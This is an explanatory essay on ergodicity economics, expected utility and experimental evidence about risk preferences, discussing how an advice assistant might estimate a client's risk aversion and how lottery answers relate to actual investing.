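Suppose a client has $1,000 and will play 100 rounds of the compounding coin, staking the same share of their wealth each time. The table gives the share that maximises expected utility for different values of η, which shows how much the growth-rate view would change an assistant's advice.

| η | Share to stake | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
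| 0.4 | 62% | $460 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 1 | 25% | $1,860 |
| 2 | 12% | $1,590 |

If the client's lottery answers imply an η of 0.4, an assistant that follows the fixed-utility view stakes 62%, while one that follows the growth-rate view stakes 25% whatever the answers were. The second assistant has to find out whether the client's money compounds, perhaps by checking whether an account's ups and downs get larger as the balance grows. Once it knows this, it has little left to infer about the client's own risk preferences.

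Lottery answers would still provide some information. Peters and Adamou write that an observed utility function "encodes a perceived wealth process", so a client's caution may reflect the situation they believe they are in. A client who refuses the one-off coin toss may be treating it as one of many compounding bets. If that belief is wrong for the decision they face, the assistant should explain the difference rather than copy their caution.

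This advice depends on the claims that people choose in a way that makes their wealth grow fastest and that they should do so. Experiments can test the first claim but cannot establish the second, because people might all behave this way by mistake.

### Almost certainly richer, but not better off

The economist Paul Samuelson spent years arguing against the claim that people should maximise growth. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, discusses a belief that had repeatedly tempted other writers. They thought that maximising the growth rate over a long series of investments would come close to maximising expected utility, whatever a person's utility function.

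The compounding coin shows why this is wrong. Suppose two players start with 1,000 each and bet on the same tosses. One stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss, and the other stakes half. The last two columns give the certainty equivalent of each plan for a person with an η of 0.5.

| Tosses | Chance that the quarter-staker is ahead | Value of staking a quarter | Value of staking half |
|---|---|---|---|
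| 1 | 50% | 1,009 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 69% | 2,540 | 3,460 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 11 million | 248 million |

As the number of tosses grows, the quarter-staker becomes almost certain to finish richer than the half-staker, yet a person with an η of 0.5 prefers staking half by an ever wider margin. This is because in the rare sequences where the half-staker finishes richer, they can be so far ahead that these sequences outweigh all the others.

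For more cautious people, a quarter is too much to stake. Someone who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss has a 31% chance of owning less after 100 tosses than they started with. A person with an η of 2 values this plan at exactly 1,000, the same as not playing. They would do better to stake an eighth and accept slower growth.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), another reprint, Samuelson grants that an investor who maximises growth will beat him with odds that approach certainty. He still prefers to act on his "own tastes for risk".

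That near-certainty can also take a long time to reach. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the growth-maximising strategy needs many plays to show its advantage in risky cases such as many business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, though a moderate number can be enough when risk is low.

Supporters of the growth-rate view can answer that the half-staker's advantage comes from sequences that hardly anyone will experience. But a person with an η of 0.5 already knows how rare those sequences are and wants to take the chance. Toda (2024) observes in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* that Samuelson's criticism is valid for those who accept expected utility theory but will not persuade those who reject the theory.

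Peters and Adamou go further and argue that maximising expected utility is guaranteed to reduce a person's actual utility over time unless their utility function matches the dynamics. This is true of a risk-neutral player who stakes everything on the compounding coin, but not in general. The person with an η of 2 who stakes an eighth does not maximise growth, yet their wealth and utility almost surely rise in the long run.

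Doctor and colleagues reject the underlying complaint that nobody experiences an expected utility. Expected utility is an average used to compare options before the outcome is known, and no one has to receive it. Whenever people make a risky decision, they consider consequences that never happen, and they can do so even for a choice they will make only once.

### Doctor and colleagues' counterexample

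Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing by the growth rate seems to lead to a terrible decision. A person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that each last three rounds.

- **Process A** multiplies wealth by one thousandth in every round, with certainty.
- **Process B** multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%. Otherwise, it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power of minus 200,000, which leaves practically nothing.

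After three rounds, process A leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent, while process B has about a 99.97% chance of leaving them with $10 million. Nearly everyone would choose B, but A has the higher growth rate. Measured in powers of ten, A changes wealth by −3 a round, while B changes it by an average of 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19.

The growth rate correctly describes what would happen if the processes went on long enough. B's disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and one disaster destroys far more than the gains between disasters. But A would not have an even chance of being ahead until nearly 7,000 rounds in, and by then the person's wealth under A would have more than 20,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

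Peters (2020) responded in the same journal, *Nature Physics*, with *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. One possible defence is that the criterion Peters and Adamou set out concerns what happens after enough time has passed, and three rounds are not enough. But this defence narrows the criterion's use. If it does not apply to three rounds, some other preference has to settle the choice. A client with a limited number of years to invest may also be far from the point at which growth becomes almost certain.

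The example is also awkward for part of the fixed-utility view. Someone with logarithmic utility over final wealth, or an isoelastic function with η above 1, would also choose A, because these functions assign extremely low utility to wealth near zero. However, with one additional dollar that neither process affects, the person with logarithmic utility would choose B. Defenders of fixed utility can therefore blame the formula's behaviour near zero and choose another function. Defenders of the growth-rate view cannot choose another function, because the dynamics determine it.

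### Money that people spend

Doctor and colleagues make the more practical objection that people spend money along the way. Spending slows growth. The quarter-staker's wealth typically grows by 0.6% per toss, so if they spend 1% of it after every toss, it typically shrinks. A person who cared only about long-run growth would keep putting off spending. Doctor and colleagues add that outcomes without a numerical measure have no growth rate.

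The economist Toda challenges ergodicity economics with the example of an investor who lives through three periods, such as youth, middle age and retirement. In each period, the investor receives an income and decides how much to spend and how much of the rest to put into a risky asset. An economist who specifies the investor's utility function, income and returns can calculate the best plan and compare it with what people do. Toda does not see how a theory of growth maximisation would solve this problem, and concludes that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it has produced too few predictions that could be proved wrong.

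The claim that this view is untestable is too strong, and Toda's own discussion includes a counterexample. If a risky asset has expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset returns r, an investor who wants the fastest growth should put a share of (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth into the risky asset. With an expected return of 7%, a safe return of 2% and a volatility of 20%, that share is 125%, so the investor should borrow an amount equal to a quarter of their wealth and invest that too. Expected utility theory implies dividing this share by the investor's risk aversion, η, which gives about 42% if η is 3. Toda accepts that both formulas are testable. The growth formula is easier to refute because it has no parameter that can be adjusted for each person.

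Ergodicity economics has also passed a test since Toda wrote, in the experiment by Skjold and colleagues. Peters and Adamou have extended the theory beyond adding and compounding, as Peters and Gell-Mann had promised. But the extension still doesn't cover when to spend wealth, so Toda's three-period problem remains a fair challenge, and an assistant that plans for retirement has to solve a problem of this kind.

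### The dispute with Ford and Kay

Ford and Kay argue that ergodicity economics is traditional growth maximisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They object to the attempt to do without psychology, and they also hold that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory.

In their reply, Hulme and colleagues discuss uncertainty in the long run. They take Ford and Kay to mean that the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They agree that the theory would then be trivial, but argue that uncertainty is large in the cases it covers.

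The quarter-staker shows how the two sides could describe the same process differently. After 100 tosses, about two thirds of players have a growth rate between −0.5% and 1.7% a toss. After 10,000 tosses, that range narrows to between 0.5% and 0.7%, so uncertainty about the growth rate has nearly disappeared. But uncertainty about wealth has increased enormously. A player at the top of the range has about nine times as much money as one at the bottom after 100 tosses, and about five billion times as much after 10,000.

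A person who cares only about the growth rate therefore faces almost no risk in the long run, while a person who cares about the amount of money faces more and more. Mathematics can't settle whether people ought to care about the growth rate or the amount. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintained that the reply left their criticism unanswered. In a later online discussion, Ford wrote that anyone who recommends growth maximisation needs a positive justification for it, and that he doubts one exists.

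Peters and Adamou justify maximising growth on the grounds that people who do so accumulate more resources than others and come to dominate their environment. This might explain why evolution or competition would favour such behaviour. But it gives an individual a reason to adopt it only if they want to come out ahead of others in the long run, so a client who would prefer a smaller but safer pension is not making a mistake.

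### How far people follow the growth rate

As a description of how people choose, the growth-rate view has better support, because the Copenhagen experiments found roughly the values it predicts.

The view explains ordinary lottery experiments less well. Collins notes that people often refuse favourable bets that add or subtract money. Many of these bets are so favourable that even a person maximising the growth of compounding wealth would accept them, so supporters can't explain those refusals by saying that people see the bet as a small part of a life in which wealth compounds. For example, Holt and Laury's prizes of a few dollars are tiny compared with what most people own. A growth maximiser should therefore be almost risk neutral about them whether gains and losses add or compound, but most of Holt and Laury's subjects were more cautious.

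Collins points out that money outside the laboratory is as much of a problem for this view as for the fixed-utility view. If a participant in the first Copenhagen experiment had another 49,000 kroner outside the game and wanted all their wealth to grow as fast as possible, their apparent η on the compounding day would have been only about 0.02. The mathematics of growth doesn't explain why participants seem to have considered only the money in the game.

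Differences between people are also a problem for the strong form of the view, which holds that the dynamics alone determine how cautious someone is. Doctor and colleagues quote Peters, who wrote in 2019, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". They reply that thousands of economic studies have found differences in risk attitudes, including one with 2,939 participants from 30 countries. They add that economists have used such differences to explain behaviour such as smoking and saving too little.

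Many of those differences could come from circumstances, because a wage earner and an investor face different wealth dynamics. But everyone in the 2026 experiment played under the same two rules, and some people still tended to be more cautious than others under both. Participants may have brought habits from their different lives into the laboratory, although the researchers could infer little about their η from their incomes.

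A weaker form of the growth-rate view can accommodate these results. The way wealth grows would set people's average risk aversion, and individuals would vary around that average in ways that partly persist across settings. A learner could then start with an η of 1 for a client whose savings compound, and adjust it based on the client's choices about compounding gambles. The adjustment could matter a good deal, since a client with an η of 0.5 should stake half their wealth on a coin flip for which a client with an η of 2 should stake an eighth.

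## The view that risk attitudes depend on how people are asked

On the constructed-preference view, people often have no settled answer about how much risk to take. They work one out when asked, and the result depends on the display, the wording and the other options. A learner that starts with an η of 1 and adjusts it to a client's choices about compounding gambles assumes that those choices reflect the client's risk preferences, but on this view they also reflect how the questions were asked.

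### Many measures of the same people

If risk aversion is a fixed trait, different ways of measuring it should give similar results for the same person. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, collected 39 measures from 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were self-reported attitudes to risk, and eight were reports of risky habits such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, including lotteries, a price list and a balloon-pumping game, and nearly all the tasks paid real money. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later combined 33 long-running surveys, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents.

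| Average correlation between | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-reported attitudes | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of risky habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A behavioural task and a self-reported attitude | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| A behavioural task and a risky habit | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

These correlations are low. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives 0.5 as a common benchmark for treating two measures as measuring the same thing. Frey and colleagues also ranked their participants from boldest to most cautious on each behavioural task and averaged each person's ranks. The spread of these averages was almost exactly what random rankings on every task would have produced.

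Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) compared six methods, all behavioural. People's risk preferences were inconsistent across them in absolute level, in rank and in fitted model parameters such as η. According to the University of Basel's project page, the two 2017 papers use the same dataset, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Friedman, Habib and colleagues (2022), in *Varieties of risk preference elicitation*, studied which features of a task affect the risk preferences it measures. Each participant completed several rounds of five tasks that differed in small steps. In some tasks, participants chose between two lotteries, and in others they chose a portfolio from a continuous range. Some tasks used text and others used a spatial display. The researchers summarised the answers with the isoelastic formula and with a measure that doesn't assume a formula. Features of the tasks explained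 much of the variation in people's measured preferences and in how closely any two tasks agreed.

People can show fairly similar risk attitudes across similar tasks. *Eliciting risk preferences* reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 people played two simple games. In one they chose how much to invest, and in the other they picked a lottery from an ordered list. Their risk attitudes were fairly stable across the two. The correlation of 0.44 between the adding and compounding sessions of the 2026 Copenhagen experiment fits this pattern, because both sessions used images, coin tosses and the same time limits.

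### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of the disagreement comes from careless or random answers, and defenders of a stable risk preference can reply that better measurement would remove that part. A measure's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. Bagaïni and colleagues put it at 0.25 for behavioural tasks and 0.61 for self-reported attitudes. Even if two behavioural tasks measured the same trait, a reliability of 0.25 would limit their correlation to about 0.25, which is not far above the observed average of 0.20.

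Noise explains the rest of the table less well. A behavioural task and a self-report with those reliabilities could correlate at up to 0.39, but they reach only about 0.1. Frey and colleagues had 109 people repeat the measures after six months, and their two scores on the same behavioural task correlated at 0.46 on average. With that reliability, different tasks could correlate much more strongly than the 0.08 observed. When Frey and colleagues corrected every correlation for measurement error, the gap between behavioural tasks and self-reports remained. The tasks in the surveys may have agreed better because they were mostly questions about money, whereas Frey and colleagues' tasks ranged from lotteries to traffic scenes. Frey and colleagues did find that scores on several lottery tasks shared a common component, although it was not very stable over time.

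Researchers can also reduce noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the group's average, as Skjold and colleagues did. But this hierarchical estimation can't remove an effect that a task has on everyone. If a display raised every participant's η by 0.5, a hierarchical model would just estimate the higher average more precisely.

Self-reports are the strongest evidence that people have a stable attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from their 39 measures, which captures what the measures have in common. People's scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores six months later. The factor was related to many of the self-reported attitudes and risky habits, but accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer general questions by recalling similar episodes from their lives,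 which would keep their answers consistent.

People could also be consistently wrong about themselves. Frey and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the participant, while behavioural tasks correlated at about 0.1. But an assistant can't convert "I am a fairly cautious person" into an η. In the 2026 experiment, two questionnaires of this kind barely predicted participants' η under either rule.

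Even a reliable measure would be of little use to an assistant if it predicted nothing outside the laboratory. Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior under Risk*, tested this with a representative panel of the Dutch population. Their measures of risk attitude were related to risky financial decisions in the laboratory, and the simpler measures predicted those decisions better than the most complex ones. But no measure, simple or complex, was related to the risks that the same people took with their finances, health and jobs. The researchers conclude that the measures are valid in closely related settings and much less so in remote ones.

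### Changing the amounts on offer

Decision by sampling, a theory from psychology, is one account of how the options in a task could shape a utility function. In this theory, people have no internal scale for money. They judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have come across, so its value to them depends on its rank. If a task uses prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, then £200 is larger than four of the other five. If the prizes are £0, £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500, it is larger than only two. The theory therefore predicts that people will value £200 more in the first task.

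Stewart, Reimers and Harris tested the theory in experiments published in 2015. Participants made 100 or more choices between gambles, choosing, for example, between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. One group saw prizes mostly at the low end of the range, and the other saw prizes that were evenly spaced or mostly at the high end. When most prizes were small, the fitted utility function bent downwards, as it does for a risk-averse person. With other sets of prizes, it could bend upwards, as it does for someone who seeks risk. Researchers seemed able to choose the shape of people's utility functions by choosing the prizes.

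Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, put this to a much larger test. The seven researchers, who included Stewart, came from economics and psychology and had different stakes in the theory. They ran 14 new experiments and combined them with five of the original ones, for a total of 1,880 participants. The effect appeared in seven of the eight experiments that followed the original design closely. Across all 19, the two conditions differed by 0.17 on a scale where the utility of £500 is 1, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.22. (A few of the experiments varied the probabilities instead of the prizes and measured the weight people gave them.)

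The effect is real, but two further tests suggest that decision by sampling does not explain it. In four experiments, each participant made choices from both sets of prizes or probabilities, mixed together without labels. Everyone had seen the same amounts, so the theory predicts that choices from the two sets should yield the same function. The functions still differed by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.19 when separate groups saw the two sets.

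Alempaki and colleagues then compared choices without fitting a function, using 20 pairs of gambles that appeared in both conditions. In one pair, the safer gamble offered £100, which was the third-best prize in one condition and the worst in the other. The odds of choosing the safer gamble were about 10% lower in the first condition, although they should have been higher if people judge money by rank.

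If people's choices did not change in the predicted way, the fitted functions must have differed for some other reason. Alempaki and colleagues simulated 200 people with the same, almost straight utility function (an η of about 0.1) who sometimes made mistakes. The fitting method recovered the true function from both sets of prizes when the mistakes were equally large in every choice, but it produced two different functions, much like those in the experiments, when the mistakes were larger in choices with a wider range of prizes. A tendency to play safe when the stakes were high had the same effect.

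Alempaki and colleagues conclude that the original result may come from fitting the wrong model, though they don't claim that either simulation describes real participants. Their conclusion is weaker than the usual constructed-preference view, since it allows people to have stable preferences that a better model could recover. But as they also point out, nobody knows the right model, so in practice the fitted function may still change with the options on offer.

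### Stated odds and experienced outcomes

Tasks also differ in how people learn about the risks. In a decision from description, they read the outcomes and odds, as in a one-off lottery. In a decision from experience, they learn by trying the options or watching what happens. People who read that a rare outcome has a 5% chance often choose as if it were more likely than that, while those who learn from experience often choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

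One reason is that small samples tend to miss rare outcomes. A person who tries a gamble ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 5% probability. If that outcome is a loss, they may choose the gamble because they don't know about it, even if they are more cautious than someone who read the odds and refused. An observer who assumed that both people knew the odds would estimate a lower η for the one who chose the gamble.

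The Copenhagen experiments combined the two formats, because participants learnt the images' effects from experience but knew the odds of each coin toss. In 2026, they saw each image about 15 times on average before they chose, so they had little chance of missing one. The usual explanation of the gap therefore doesn't account for the rise in η under the compounding rule. Combining the formats does make those results harder to compare with studies that print the prizes and odds, such as Holt and Laury's.

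### The compounding images as a task

The two sessions in Copenhagen differed in the size of the gains and losses as well as in the rule. In 2026, the images in the adding session changed wealth by between −407 and +441 points. The images in the compounding session changed the wealth of a participant with 1,000 points by between −573 and +1,164 points, about twice the range. The gaps between images also differed.

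| Image, from worst to best | Change under the adding rule | Change under the compounding rule, at 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −407 | −573 |
| 3rd | −242 | −351 |
| 5th | −49 | +6 |
| 7th | +211 | +446 |
| 9th | +441 | +1,164 |

If people play safer when more is at stake, η would be higher in the compounding session whether or not participants understood compounding. Skjold and colleagues found that participants who experienced larger swings in wealth did not have a larger rise in η. But all participants faced a wider range of stakes in the compounding session, so comparing them with each other can't rule out an effect of that range. The public data would allow a better test, because compounding stakes shrink as wealth falls. At about 490 points, the compounding images cover the same range as the adding ones. If the range caused the extra caution, η in the compounding session should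 be lower when participants had few points.

Decision by sampling provides a more precise alternative. Moving from the 7th image to the 9th is worth 718 points in the compounding session and 230 in the other, but it is two ranks in both. Someone who judged images by rank would therefore seem to value large gains much less in the compounding session. The shortcut of adding up ranks could imitate growth maximisation in the 2021 experiment, and it works nearly as well with the 2026 images. In 92 of the 126 different choices that Skjold and colleagues used under each rule, one gamble has a higher total rank, and that gamble always makes wealth grow faster under both rules.

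In the other 34 choices, the ranks are tied. For example, one choice in the adding session is between a gamble with outcomes of −305.5 or +108.5 (ranks 2 and 6) and a gamble with outcomes of −241.5 or −49 (ranks 3 and 5). A participant who goes by rank has no reason to prefer either gamble, while one who wants their wealth to grow should pick the first, which is better by about 47 points on average. Anyone with the data could check whether participants favoured the faster-growing gamble in these 34 choices or split evenly.

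The results of Alempaki and colleagues make rank an unlikely explanation when people can read the amounts. They are weaker evidence about the Copenhagen experiment, where participants saw only abstract images and had 2.2 seconds to respond. It may be much easier there to remember which of two images is better than to remember how much better it is.

Another possible problem is that participants' errors may grow with the range of outcomes. Skjold and colleagues simulated players with known values of η, from −0.5 to 1.5, and their method recovered those values. This shows that the method works if real participants make mistakes in the same way as the simulated players. Alempaki and colleagues found that a fitted function can be wrong when participants' mistakes differ from those assumed in the fitting.

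The raw choices from 2021 partly address this problem, because participants picked the logarithmic option more often on the compounding day (72% compared with 49%). But the gambles differed between the two days, unlike the 20 pairs that Alempaki and colleagues compared. For example, given the choices in the earlier table and a wealth of 1,000 kroner, a person with a fixed η of 0.75 would pick the wider gamble on the adding day and the narrower one on the compounding day. The difference in gambles could therefore explain part of the shift in raw choices. The fitted values of η account for the different amounts, but they depend on the assumed pattern of errors. Offering the same final amounts under both rules would avoid both problems.

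### Outcomes that are hard to assess

Doctor and colleagues attribute the rise in η partly to people's dislike of unknown probabilities, and add that complicated calculations can themselves put people off. Both reactions would raise the fitted η, although neither is related to the curvature of a utility function.

The compounding images were harder to learn. In the adding session, an image that added 309.5 points did so every time. In the compounding session, an image that multiplied wealth by 1.184 added 184 points to a total of 1,000 but 368 to a total of 2,000. Participants never saw the factors, so to assess a gamble exactly, they had to work out two of them from changes of different sizes and apply them to their current wealth.

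Mistakes about the size of an image's effect could make a risk-neutral person look cautious. Suppose a participant with 1,000 points chooses between two gambles. The first multiplies their wealth by either 0.427 or 2.164, and the second by either 0.841 or 1.446. The first leaves them with 1,296 points on average and the second with 1,144, so a risk-neutral person should take the first. But if they remember the best image as adding 700 points instead of 1,164, they will value the first gamble at 1,064 and take the second, as a person with logarithmic utility would.

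Some evidence from ordinary lotteries also links confusion with caution. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari make a choice, practise with real dice for 24 rounds and then choose again. In some tasks, students picked one lottery from a short list, and in others they completed a longer price list like Holt and Laury's. Students who made errors recording their dice rolls and payoffs during practice were more likely to become risk averse, but only in the price lists.

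The design of a price list may explain part of this. In the ten-row version that Caferra and colleagues used, a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices. Someone who picked at random in every row would make five on average and look slightly risk averse. Confusion can therefore raise measured risk aversion even in someone who does not dislike risk or complexity.

Skjold and colleagues checked whether the compounding session was harder to learn. Participants identified the better of two images about equally often in both sessions, so they had learnt the order of the images under each rule. The rise in η appeared in both halves of the choices, which makes it unlikely that participants were cautious only because they were still learning. They also saw their wealth throughout, so they did not have to guess what amount the factors would multiply.

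In Brussels, students who saw printed numbers and had no clock showed little caution about compounding bets, which is consistent with the explanation that difficulty causes caution. An experimenter could test this explanation by making the adding session harder, for example by showing each image only a few times. If it is correct, η should rise there too.

The growth-rate view predicts the size of the rise, and choosing by rank predicts it approximately, but difficulty alone does not. Doctor and colleagues regard growth and uncertainty as complementary. They write that both are central to the experiment, so a model that covers only one will be incomplete.

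### Repeated choices also come from a task

A designer who accepts that one-off lotteries give the wrong η for compounding investments might instead estimate it from repeated decisions, such as a client's trades in an investment app. On the constructed-preference view, these trades also depend on how the choices are posed. The app determines which funds appear together, whether returns are shown in dollars or percentages, and how quickly the client has to decide. If the client's lottery answers imply an η of 0.4 and their trades imply 1.1, the difference may be due to compounding, the app or both.

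A learner needs choices that vary the rule and the display independently to separate these effects. It could show the same adding gamble once as printed amounts and once as a chart, then do the same with a compounding gamble. If η is 0.7 higher for the compounding gamble under both displays, compounding is a plausible cause. If η rises only when the client sees charts, the learner should not apply the higher value to decisions the client makes from printed figures.

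An assistant that writes its own questions has a further problem, because it also chooses the range of amounts. To test whether the range matters, it could ask the same question twice, once among questions with mostly small prizes and once among questions with mostly large ones. If the client gives the same answer both times but the fitted η differs, the model is wrong, perhaps because it assumes that people make equally large mistakes in every choice. If the client's answer changes, a better model of the client's mistakes may not be enough, and the assistant would have to learn how the client's choices depend on the other options.

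## Whether lottery answers predict how people invest

An assistant that uses an estimate of η to choose investments turns any error in η into an error in the portfolio. Suppose an investor expects stocks to return 5% a year more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 18%. Under expected utility theory, the formula that Toda discusses gives:

share in stocks = 0.05 / (0.18² × η) = 1.54 / η

If the investor keeps a share s of their wealth in stocks, borrowing if s is above 100%, their wealth typically outgrows the safe investment by about 0.05s − ½ × 0.18² × s² a year. The second term is the growth lost to swings in value, which is also why one head and one tail of the compounding coin produce a loss.

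| Where the η might come from | η | Share in stocks | Typical yearly growth, relative to the safe investment | What $1,000 becomes in 30 years, relative to $1,000 invested safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adding game in Copenhagen | 0.1 | 1,543% | −95% | practically nothing |
| The lottery answers of the person with the savings | 0.4 | 386% | −4.7% | $235 |
| Maximising growth | 1 | 154% | +3.9% | $3,180 |
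| A fairly cautious investor | 3 | 51% | +2.2% | $1,900 |
| Refusing "lose 100 or gain 110" with 10,000 | 9 | 17% | +0.8% | $1,275 |

Underestimating η does more damage than overestimating it. Any η below 0.5 leads to a portfolio that typically falls behind the safe investment, and with 1,543% of wealth in stocks, a 6.5% drop in prices would wipe the investor out if they could not sell in time. An η of 9 only slows growth, which somebody who really is that cautious should accept. But refusing a small bet is poor evidence of such caution, as Rabin's theorem implies.

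The inputs are illustrative. If stocks return only 3% more than the safe investment, the share of wealth held in stocks falls by two fifths at every η. Many savers also can't or won't borrow to invest. With a limit of 100% in stocks, every η below 1.54 leads to the same portfolio, so the rise from 0.10 to 1.06 that Skjold and colleagues measured would not change the portfolio. For an assistant that manages an ordinary savings account, the difference between an η of 3 and an η of 9 matters much more.

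### Gambles and questionnaires compared with real portfolios

The most direct test of whether gambles predict investing comes from *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues, 2020), which studied 4,414 clients of the investment company Vanguard aged 55 or over. The researchers asked each client to choose between a guaranteed $100,000 to spend next year and an even chance of doubling that amount or seeing it fall by some percentage. They varied the size of the fall, then repeated the question with $50,000. These are one-off lotteries, but they avoid the problem of tiny bets because the stakes are a large part of what a person lives on.

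About half the clients refused a gamble with even chances of doubling their spending or cutting it by a fifth. The average answer corresponded to an η of 2.9. With the inputs used for the table, that implies holding 53% in stocks, close to the 56% the clients held on average. But Ameriks and colleagues also asked clients what returns they expected, and the average was 6% a year with a volatility of only 12%. If the safe return is 1%, those beliefs and an η of 2.9 imply a share of about 120%, so the match is partly luck.

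The gambles were much worse at predicting differences between clients. Clients with more risk tolerance did hold more stocks, but Ameriks and colleagues found that the relationship was only about 5% as strong as standard theory predicts, even after they corrected for random errors in the answers. A client at the 25th percentile of risk tolerance had an η of about 6, and one at the 75th percentile had an η of about 2.4. With the table's inputs, their stock shares should differ by 38 percentage points, but a relationship 5% as strong implies a difference of about 2 points.

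It is unclear whether the gambles or the portfolios misrepresent what people want. Beliefs about stocks had an equally weak effect on holdings. About 17% of the clients expected stocks to lose value but still had a substantial amount invested in them. Habit, old decisions and reluctance to change a portfolio could weaken the link between people's current preferences and what they own. An assistant that learned from holdings alone would treat any such inertia as a preference. The sample also leaves out younger people and nearly everyone who owns no stocks, and these groups might show a stronger relationship between lottery answers and investments. However, Charness and colleagues found no such relationship in their representative Dutch panel.

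In some surveys, general questions about willingness to take risk predict how people invest somewhat better than lottery answers do. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,859 American households with at least $5,000 in financial assets. The survey asked how much financial risk people were willing to take and offered four answers, from none to substantial. Households one level apart differed by 10.4 percentage points in the share of their financial assets held in stocks, after adjustment for age, education, income and wealth. In a later survey that used a scale from 0 to 10, a one-point difference in the answer went with a difference of only 0.9 percentage points in stock share. At that rate, the full scale covers a difference of 9 percentage points, less than one step on the older scale. The surveys took place in different years and covered different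 households, but the contrast is still a reason not to infer a fixed stock share from an answer.

Portfolios that financial advisers manage seem to match clients' questionnaire answers more closely. Thompson, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Financial Advice*, examined the accounts of 27,644 clients of a Canadian investment firm. Each client's questionnaire produced a target allocation across five categories of risk. For both the target and the actual portfolio, the researchers calculated the yearly loss that the client had a 1% chance of exceeding. The median was 12.2% for the targets and 10.9% for the portfolios, and 86.7% of clients were taking no more risk than their target allowed.

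This is weak evidence that the questionnaire predicted anything. Canadian rules require advisers to recommend investments that suit the client's recorded profile, so an adviser has good reason to stay below the target whatever the client would have chosen alone. Thompson and colleagues compare the target to a guard rail. *Measuring the gap between elicited and revealed risk for investors*, the published version of their study, describes the difference as a safety buffer that advisers build into their recommendations. The researchers also found that advisers rarely changed a portfolio after the client's recorded risk tolerance changed.

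### How people handle bets that compound

Even a perfect measure of someone's preferences would predict their investments badly if they did not know how to act on those preferences when money compounds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, which was enough time for about 300 tosses. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing on heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They were told about this limit only when a bet could take them to it.

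Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of the balance on heads every time. The players' average of 15% would correspond to an η of about 1.3 if they had staked it steadily. A slightly low stake was also sensible in view of the limit. But the average conceals very erratic betting:

- 18 players staked their whole balance on a single toss.
- 41 bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times.
- 28% lost practically everything, and a third finished with less than they started with.
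- 21% reached the limit or came close to it.

According to Haghani and Dewey, a player who bet a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads would have had a 95% chance of reaching the limit. An assistant that took the players' average stake of 15% and bet it on heads every time would therefore have done far better for most players than they did on their own.

Risk preferences can't explain much of this behaviour. The same stake on heads offers the same prize with a better chance, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bet on tails. The players who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Only five players had heard of Kelly's rule, and in interviews afterwards people found staking a constant share of their balance unintuitive. If a learner fitted one η to all these bets, the estimate would reflect the players' confusion as well as their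 caution. Haghani and Dewey did not give the players any one-off lotteries, so their experiment can't show whether people who are cautious in lotteries also stake less when money compounds.

One source of confusion is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly a sum grows when gains earn further gains. A researcher can measure it by asking people what $1,000 will be worth after a given number of years at a given interest rate, then comparing their answers with the correct amount. At 5% for 30 years, the correct amount is $4,322. A person who ignored compounding would add $50 for each year and answer $2,500, which is 42% too low. Over five years, the same mistake gives $1,250 instead of $1,276, which is only 2% too low. The bias can therefore have a large effect on a choice about retirement even if it has little effect on one about next year.

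The bias could raise or lower measured risk aversion. It may have made people more cautious in Copenhagen, as Doctor and colleagues suggest. But a person who adds percentages would expect fifty heads and fifty tails of the compounding coin to produce a gain of 500%, when they would wipe out more than 99% of the money. That person would accept the hundred tosses because of bad arithmetic, and an observer would record a low η.

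How often people see their results also affects how much they invest, even when they understand the investment. In an experiment published by Gneezy and Potters in 1997, people decided how much to put into a risky asset in each of nine rounds. The asset gained 250% with a probability of one third and otherwise lost everything. Participants who decided and saw results only once every three rounds invested more than those who did so every round.

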